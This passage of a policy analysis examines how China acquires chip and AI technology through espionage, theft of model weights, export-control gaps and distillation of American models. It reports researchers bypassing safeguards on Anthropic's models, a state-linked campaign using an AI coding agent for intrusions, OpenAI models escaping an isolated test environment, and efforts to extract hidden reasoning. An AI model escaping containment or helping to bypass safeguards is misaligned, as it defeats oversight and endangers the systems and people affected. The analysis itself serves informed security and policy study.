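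Robert Farley, who writes about military technology, accepted much of this for the most advanced systems. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he objected that governments have export controls because technical difficulty alone doesn't stop technology from spreading. He also thought the theory left out the arms trade, through which a country can buy what it can't copy. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and that China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth. The evidence on their prediction is mixed. China has since built hundreds of J-20 stealth fighters, but outsiders can't easily tell how they compare with the American F-22.

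Farley's point about trade applies well to chips. CXMT copied a complex process of some 600 steps, but it could buy the machines, which contained much of the complexity. DRAM is also a standard product that competes on price, so a slightly worse memory chip still sells for slightly less, whereas a fighter jet slightly worse than its opponent may be shot down. Copying a chip that only has to be good enough is therefore probably easier than a theory about the best weapons would suggest.

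EUV lithography fits the theory much better because it depends on thousands of suppliers and requires such precision that a machine built from an almost correct design would make no chips.

The theory is also mainly about reverse engineering and hacking, which obtain objects and files. The Gillis are probably right that both methods leave out a great deal. Hiring, however, also brings in a person's tacit knowledge, and both CXMT and the Shenzhen project depended on people who had done the work before. If that is typical, losing an experienced team can do more damage than losing a server full of documents, and an export licence rule can do little about someone who retires from ASML and moves to China.

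Companies and courts can't do much to stop the theft either. European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees, and ASML's contracts are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continued to operate in Beijing with government support. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reported that one China watcher called the Shenzhen project a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The Dutch government is now preparing rules that would require research institutions to screen staff who work on sensitive technology.

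### Whether controls lead to more theft

The American Security Project warned that closing the open market might push China towards theft. East Germany is the best historical evidence for this. Western countries began to restrict exports to the communist bloc soon after the Second World War, and Glitz and Meyersson describe East German industrial espionage as largely a response. The amount of information the Stasi received rose from 1979 to a record 15,658 items in 1988, while the West tightened its embargo. But the increase began two years before Ronald Reagan took office and the embargo became much stricter. East Germany's leaders had also decided in the 1970s to become a power in computing, which would have given the Stasi reason to collect more information anyway.

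The timing of the Shenzhen project also suggests that export controls encouraged China to copy the machines. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales to China, and China started its recruiting drive the next year. If ASML had been free to sell China its machines, Beijing would have had much less reason to pay for a copy. But the engineer whom ASML sued had left with its secrets before that drive began.

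CXMT is evidence against the idea that controls are the main cause of theft. Its executives allegedly set out to take Samsung's recipe when no American rule stopped them from buying equipment. Samsung wasn't selling it, and developing one would have taken years. Thieves still target technology that the AI chip rules hardly cover. In August 2026 a Seoul court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked secrets about image sensors, the chips in phone cameras, while looking for work at companies including Huawei's chip unit (Wang (2026), in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*).

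Export controls may affect what people steal more than how much they steal. A ban on a machine makes its design more valuable, because building a copy becomes the only way to get one. It also makes recipes for that machine less valuable, because the thief has nothing to run them on. A ban on EUV machines should therefore make thieves more interested in ASML and Zeiss and less interested in how TSMC uses their equipment. The known cases fit this pattern, but there are too few to prove it.

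The East German data offer a partial test of whether spying can replace trade. Glitz and Meyersson found that spying helped industries about equally, regardless of how much they could import. If it had simply replaced trade, it should have helped most in the industries that could import least. They suggest that industries that couldn't import had more need of stolen knowledge but lacked the foreign equipment that would have made it useful, and that these two effects cancelled out.

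Nobody has run a similar test on the chip controls. It would require comparing thefts of controlled and uncontrolled technology before and after 2022, which the records don't yet allow. Investigators have also searched harder since the controls began, so a rise in cases could mean only that they are catching more thieves. Cases can also take years to surface. Six years passed before an unrelated investigation turned up the photographs of Samsung's recipe. If the 2022 rules encouraged more theft, many of those cases could still be unknown.

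## Theft of AI models and designs by hackers and insiders

Samsung's stolen recipe was useful to CXMT because CXMT could buy the machines to go with it. AI companies are more exposed to theft because their most valuable products are computer files, some of which will run on chips that China already has. A thief can copy a file without getting anything past customs, and because the owner still has the original, the theft can go unnoticed for months.

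### What a thief can copy

A chip design is a set of files describing the circuits, along with documents and software that explain how to use them. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Someone who stole a TPU design would still need a factory to make the chip, and export controls already keep Chinese firms from using the best foreign ones. Engineers also lay out a chip for one factory's process, so moving the design to a Chinese factory would mean redoing much of the work. The thief would mostly learn how Google solved its design problems.

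Training methods are much harder to guard. They are found in code, documents, messages and people's memories, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND. Some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. A company can't lock this knowledge in one place, because its researchers need it every day.

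Chip controls do not stop training techniques from leaking, and a good technique can help as much as a large number of extra chips. On Epoch AI's central estimate, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. A stolen technique that halved the computing needed to train a model would help Chinese training as much as another 1.9 million, nearly three times what smugglers had brought in. Few single techniques are that good, and Chinese developers find many of their own.

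Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are large but easy to move. American laboratories mostly keep the size of their models secret, so the open-weight Kimi K3 is a convenient example. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, give its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte each, that is 2.8 terabytes. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could carry it in

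2.8 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 22,400 seconds

or a little over six hours. A ten-gigabit line would need less than 40 minutes. By comparison, a full rack of Nvidia's current AI chips weighs between one and two tonnes, and a smuggler has to move it by lorry, ship or plane.

### The known cases

Hackers were trying to steal chip designs well before the 2022 controls. In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported that a group it called Chimera, which it linked to China, had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip firms over about two years, looking for designs and source code. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chimera had also been inside the network of NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 to early 2020, and had taken chip designs. NXP said the intrusion caused it no material damage. NXP is best known for chips in cars and bank cards, which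 the AI chip rules mostly don't cover.

The best-documented theft of AI technology was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, covering Google's TPUs, GPU systems, custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

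In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, a Reuters story. His ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The trade secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing.

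Each of those seven counts carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Business Today also reports a $25,000 fine, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the sanctions covered five Chinese organisations.

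What China gained from this is unclear. The Justice Department's account of the trial describes plans and pitches to investors, but no working supercomputer. Ding's sentence is far lighter than the seven years a Seoul court gave Jeon for leaking Samsung's technology, so it may do little to deter other engineers. Not all such thieves work for China. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that a man working in Arizona was sentenced to time served for conspiring to steal chip design data, in a case with no known Chinese link.

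Hackers also use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's own coding agent, which did an estimated 80 to 90% of the detailed work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and that people had to check the agent's results because it sometimes made them up. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the victims but didn't name them publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them designed chips or AI models.

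Such attacks are getting cheaper. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full AI attempt on a simulated company network at about £65. In July British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The simulated network was weakly defended, and Woodward and Rogoyski stress that real campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses. Still, a hacker can download Kimi K3 and run it on rented chips without needing a licence.

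No company or government has publicly reported that hackers or spies stole the weights of a leading closed model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The first was Meta's LLaMA in 2023, whose weights Meta had shared with outside researchers. The second, in early 2024, was a model that the French company Mistral had given to early customers. In both cases, someone who already had access passed the files on.

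This record is only mildly reassuring. State hackers often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and a laboratory that finds them may choose not to disclose the breach. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, though reportedly not from the systems that held its models. The public learned of it from the press more than a year later.

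### How well laboratories protect their weights

RAND researchers interviewed about thirty experts, including security staff from AI companies and people from national security agencies. They then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logins that need a second proof of identity |
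| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights in storage cut off from outside networks, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

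RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a government wants the weights. SL4 covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the few it cares about most, but even SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

The levels are also cumulative, and strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through an employee or a less protected copy left elsewhere.

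Limits on output show how a defender can use the size of the weights. A model's answers are small. Suppose that a group of servers produces 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for its customers, at about four bytes each. That is 40 kilobytes a second. If the hardware lets no more than this out, copying Kimi K3 by that route would take

2.8 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 40,000 bytes per second = 70 million seconds

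or about 2.2 years. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful. Others called them ineffective and said they would badly disrupt legitimate work. The calculation does assume that the servers have no other way out, and real ones need updates, repairs and people to look after them.

Laboratories don't publish enough about their security for outsiders to place them on this scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI on data centres and model weights, guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. If either estimate is right, these laboratories can expect to stop most criminals but not a determined state.

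A laboratory can be wrong about its own defences. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody was trying to steal weights, but the escape was a failure of the kind of isolation that the higher levels depend on.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, the security level meant to resist a state, was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Laboratories can't lock their weights away because they need them all day to answer customers and run experiments. RAND therefore called for new hardware that can use the weights without letting them out.

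Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation to protect training methods, so that each person learns only the part they need. At the higher security levels, staff might work in isolated buildings, undergo intensive vetting, and accept limits on remote work, travel and communication. AI researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, so these measures could slow them down considerably. A company that adopted them alone would fear falling behind its rivals, which is one reason to think governments would have to pay for them or require them.

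Reaching SL5 would also take years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to set detailed requirements for the level, contains 43 controls and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take longest to arrange. Some of the people who developed RAND's levels have proposed a national "sprint" towards SL5 in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Until SL5 is in place, a state that makes stealing the best American models a priority will probably be able to do so.

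### What stolen weights would give China

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model at once, without the company's monitoring or refusals, but RAND says the thief would also need the model's architecture and enough chips to run it. The architecture is the arrangement of the model's calculations. It takes up little space, and a skilled team might work it out from the weights.

Running a model costs far less than creating it. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent for every thousand tokens that such a model produces. At that price, $78 million would pay for

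78,000,000 ÷ 0.005 × 1,000 ≈ 16 trillion tokens

or about 12 trillion words. The thief would also save the cost of failed experiments, which doesn't appear in the training bill.

The number of chips a thief needs depends on how widely they want to use the model. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so about 20 of them can hold 2,800 gigabytes of weights. Three standard servers of eight chips each would leave some memory for running the model. Chinese universities and institutes bought more than twice that many restricted chips in the procurement records that C4ADS found, although those chips were spread among several buyers and may have had less memory. Each of the internet companies that reportedly obtained 10,000 H200s could run about 400 copies of the model.

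Chip controls therefore can't prevent a Chinese intelligence agency from using a stolen model of this size, but they can make it harder for a company to serve hundreds of millions of customers with one. How much protection this gives depends on which uses are most dangerous or profitable. Finding weaknesses in an enemy's software may take only a few dozen copies. But if the main advantage comes from thousands of copies working on research day and night, the country with more chips keeps a large lead even after a theft. McGuire's argument that China needs chips as well as models is therefore strong for research on that scale but weak for finding software weaknesses.

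Stolen weights also aren't enough to learn how to build the next model, because they contain the result of training but not the data, the procedure or the many failed attempts. The thief can train the model further for much less than the cost of starting again, and can use its answers to train other models. But the original laboratory will soon have a better model, so stealing the best American one would close China's gap of several months only until the next release.

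This is much like what happened to the Soviet copies of IBM's computers, with two differences. A Soviet factory needed years to copy a machine, but a laboratory with enough chips could run a stolen model within days. China is also close to the frontier in AI, and spying helped East Germany most in industries where it was close to the West. A state that could steal each new model soon after it was finished wouldn't need to know how to build one.

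### Export controls on the models themselves

The US government has twice tried to bring AI models under export law. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave model weights their own code, 4E091, on the Commerce Control List. The code covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but not open ones, which anybody could already download. Laboratories would have needed a licence to send the covered weights to data centres in many countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to start complying, so the code stayed in the regulations, unused, until the November 2026 rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster notes.

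The second attempt took effect immediately. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5, which was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to selected organisations. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Without those safeguards, users could use the models to find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that, in the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military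 intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had to comply at once and had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Businesses and government users in allied countries, including some that used the models for cyber defence, lost access without warning.

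Lawyers doubted that the department had the authority for this. It had sent many companies similar private letters before, but those concerned sales to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown said it was also new for the department to treat the model itself as controlled technology and access over a network as an export. Treating network access as an export contradicted BIS's long-standing advice on remote access, and even the rule on rented chips five months later did not treat such access as an export.

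A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Members of Congress wrote to the department to ask whether it had held the consultation and given the public notice that the law requires for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Some people suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had named a supply chain risk in February. However, officials asked OpenAI in the same month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI agreed, so the government got a similar result without a licence requirement.

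The dispute ended in negotiation before a court could rule on the legal question. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Anthropic also agreed to strengthen its safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to MeriTalk. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

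The order arguably worked as a way to get safeguards fixed quickly, but it was a crude protection against China. It cut off allies and American users to reach a few hostile ones, and the Chinese group behind the 2025 campaign had used Anthropic's coding agent even though the company doesn't offer its services in China. The order also did nothing to make the weights harder to steal, because they stayed on servers with the same security as before.

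Mayer Brown suggests a narrower control, in which BIS could publish technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about so that developers would know in advance which ones are covered. The House bill on remote access would give BIS clearer authority over customers who use a model through a network. For now, the weights code is gone and the June letter has been withdrawn, so no export control applies specifically to Anthropic's models or to any other developer's weights.

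## Copying AI models by training on their answers

A company can copy part of what an AI model does without access to its weights. It pays to use the model, asks it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. The technique is standard. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the smaller and cheaper Gemini Flash. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distil American models against their owners' wishes.

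### How a student learns from a teacher

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the method to a 2015 paper on image recognition by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google. It carries over easily to language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model calculates a probability for every token it knows. In classical distillation the developer has the teacher's probabilities, p, and adjusts the student to bring its own probabilities, q, as close to them as possible. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

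D(p, q) = sum over all tokens x of p(x) × ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%, while the student gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.37, and it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched. Training reduces the divergence by changing the student's weights a little at a time across a huge number of examples. Even the teacher's 8% for Sydney is useful, because it shows that Sydney is a far more plausible mistake than "Tuesday". Hinton's version raises such small probabilities before comparing them, so that they count for more.

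Most companies with leading models don't reveal these probabilities, so an outside customer sees only text. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the customer then trains the student directly on what the teacher wrote. For each token x in the teacher's answer, training tries to reduce −ln q(x), which is small when the student considers that token likely. A single answer of "Canberra" contains no information about Sydney. Over many answers, though, a teacher that picks tokens according to its probabilities will write Sydney about 8% of the time, and

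average of −ln q(x) = D(p, q) + a constant that depends only on the teacher

Reducing the average therefore also reduces the divergence. A customer who sees only the text can approach the same result as someone who sees the full probabilities, but needs many more answers.

The most valuable text to train on is the reasoning that current models write out before they answer, often called a chain of thought. It shows the student model how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself, so American developers now hide most of it or show only a summary.

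### What the copier saves, and what it still needs

Developers first pre-train a model, teaching it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it on good worked examples and finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how a copier can use a stronger American model in this process to write training examples, spell out reasoning, remove errors from data and grade the new model's attempts.

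All of these would otherwise require skilled people or a good model of one's own. Beren (2026) says in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that the AI company Zyphra also distils other models, and suspects that Chinese laboratories do it because hiring people to write examples is slow and expensive. A small number of examples can be enough for a narrow purpose. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a Shanghai team that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model.

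Distillation also saves chips, because the teacher's answers come from American data centres. The student's developer still has to train on them, but this takes surprisingly little computing. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom CNAS cites, estimated that one set of 16 million copied exchanges held 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek has reported that its 2,048 H800s took 3.7 days to train V3 on a trillion tokens. At that speed, one pass over 400 billion tokens would take

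3.7 days × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 days

V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, 37 times as many. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, and that chip controls therefore also limit distillation. On these figures, the controls do little to stop a company from training on copied answers. They do more to limit pre-training, which produces the strong base model that the copier needs first, and the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

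Beren thinks models improve most through reinforcement learning, in which they practise on their own attempts. He thinks another model's answers are a poor substitute for this and mostly provide a starting point. The model being trained has to generate all the attempts itself, which takes chips, although an American model may grade some of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

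### The accusations

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA (the agency responsible for protecting American infrastructure from hackers) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

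Most of the published numbers on this kind of copying come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million exchanges), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

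The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger. It describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | nearly 5,000 in one group |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 5,380 in one network |
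| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | not given |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | over 1,500 |

Some of these exchanges had other purposes. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own, and saved at least some of those answers for training. The requests Moonshot forwarded included surveillance data from a user who Anthropic thinks worked for the Chinese army, and those DeepSeek forwarded included working passwords for a Russian government database.

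Anthropic based these attributions on its own records, which outsiders can't inspect. It competes with the companies it accuses and has long lobbied for chip controls. Still, OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and inventing such a detailed account would be an unusual risk for Anthropic to take.

China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Beijing also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Chinese officials had been milder in private at a meeting in Chengdu in July, where they defended distillation as a normal technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised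 nothing specific. The companies seem to have said little in public, and Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese progress

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to these companies' AI development. CNAS similarly argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for the companies to do so much of it for no benefit. This is a good argument that distillation is worth its price, but the price is low enough that a company might buy billions of tokens for a modest improvement.

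The total number of exchanges is also a limited guide to how much DeepSeek copied. DeepSeek made fewer than 1% of the 16 million exchanges, so if its exchanges were of average length, it collected only about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens. CNAS notes that DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly used 6.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, and says that an equal share of the exchanges would be orders of magnitude larger. If that share were a third, it would be roughly 8 to 21 times larger. By July 2026, DeepSeek was probably collecting more than 6.4 billion tokens a day. The evidence for heavy copying is therefore much stronger for its recent work than for the models that made it famous.

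Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before most of the twelve existed, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek later released under the same names, but they don't say so.

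They also say Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because there wasn't enough time. The export order described earlier kept Fable 5 offline from mid-June until 1 July, and K3 was out by 21 July. Moonshot may well have copied Fable 5 in those weeks and added some of the data at the last minute, but that can't explain most of what K3 can do.

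Controlled experiments show that distillation works, though not how much it has helped China. For *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small model from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B, on answers from American models and tested it on mathematics:

| Training data | School word problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
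| With the teacher's reasoning | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The jump on school problems is large, but Meta's own finished version of this model scores about 78% on the same test. The base model probably had much of the ability already, and the copied reasoning taught it to write out its steps. On the harder problems, the reasoning added only one to five points, which fits the view that a student model needs a strong base.

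Anthropic ran a test closer to the real campaigns. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. Both students learned from Claude, so the difference measures the value of the hidden reasoning, not of distillation as a whole. Anthropic also says that significant gains took fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, and that the gains spread to subjects the copied answers hardly mentioned. If this is right, a company could acquire some dangerous skills in hacking or biology without asking about either.

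Other researchers look for traces of copying in finished models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* measured how closely models' answers resembled each other and how often models misidentified themselves. It found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models, including American ones, but not in Claude, Gemini or Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, apparently drawing on the same research, reports that models from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek ranked at or near the top for these signs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the government has found "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such traces can show that a model was trained on another model's text, but not how much that training improved it.

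None of the disclosures shows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. According to CNAS, measuring this would require training a Chinese model twice under the same conditions, once with the copied data and once without. Nobody outside the companies has the base models or the data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing test scores doesn't settle the question either, because there are at least two possible reasons why Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming. Those skills may be the easiest to copy, or Chinese companies may work hardest on the skills that sell.

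A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Toner, who leads CSET, thinks it is unlikely to be the primary factor. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own work on reinforcement learning and expects that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" China. The public evidence fits Toner's and Fedasiuk's views better. It shows that distillation is common, useful and growing fast, but nobody has shown that it is the main reason the gap has narrowed.

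Sources also disagree about how closely a student model can match its teacher. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer always holds and cites the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. However, *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can match its teacher on the main test and still lack other abilities. The Shanghai researchers who copied o1 worried that relying on distillation could stifle original research. Their worry is reasonable, because spying seems to have had this effect in East Germany.

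### Why export controls miss it, and whether it is theft

American companies sell their models' answers as a service over a network, and BIS doesn't normally control that kind of access. The June order against Anthropic's models was a brief exception. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the Chinese companies go through resellers, many of which use false identities. CNAS points out that even if BIS put a reseller on the Entity List, American companies might still be allowed to answer its requests.

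The copier most clearly breaches a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Companies usually have to pursue a breach of contract through a civil lawsuit, and an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment in China, as ASML found with its former engineer. Copyright offers little help because American law protects works by human authors. Toner sees a possible trade secret claim if a competitor uses distillation to recreate a company's private training data, but the question is open.

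Officials and AI companies who call distillation theft have a stronger case against how the copiers gained access than against the copying itself. According to CNAS, using false or stolen credentials may be wire fraud or illegal access to a computer. Fedasiuk would therefore punish the fraud but not ban distillation. He argues that all AI developers distil, and that a ban would be unenforceable because any customer can turn answers into training data. American developers are also badly placed to complain about copying, since they trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's text, often without permission. But their complaint about access is different, because using a stolen card to enter a company's service clearly involves fraud, while training on a writer's work from the open internet may not.

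### Defences and penalties

Developers can check who their customers are, look for suspicious patterns across many accounts and block requests that try to draw out hidden reasoning. The three agencies also recommend that companies share warnings with each other and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

These measures seem to help. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that copiers were collecting 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI described its own defences the following month in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). These are the companies' own measurements,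 and a copier can switch to copying another model. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to models whose safeguards Zhipu's staff thought were weaker.

If Anthropic's figures hold up, they also provide a way to test the agencies' claim that distillation is central. If the claim is right, Chinese models that began training after the new defences were introduced should fall further behind, unless their developers found other models to distill or had already stored enough data.

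Measures against copying also hurt honest customers. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but a business that sends 100,000 requests a day could still see nearly 100 fail, and since September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests. Some developers also had to rewrite their software. O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning, which users pay for and which often gives the earliest sign that an AI agent is going wrong. Altering answers could be even worse, because a customer the company wrongly suspects would unknowingly pay for poor work.

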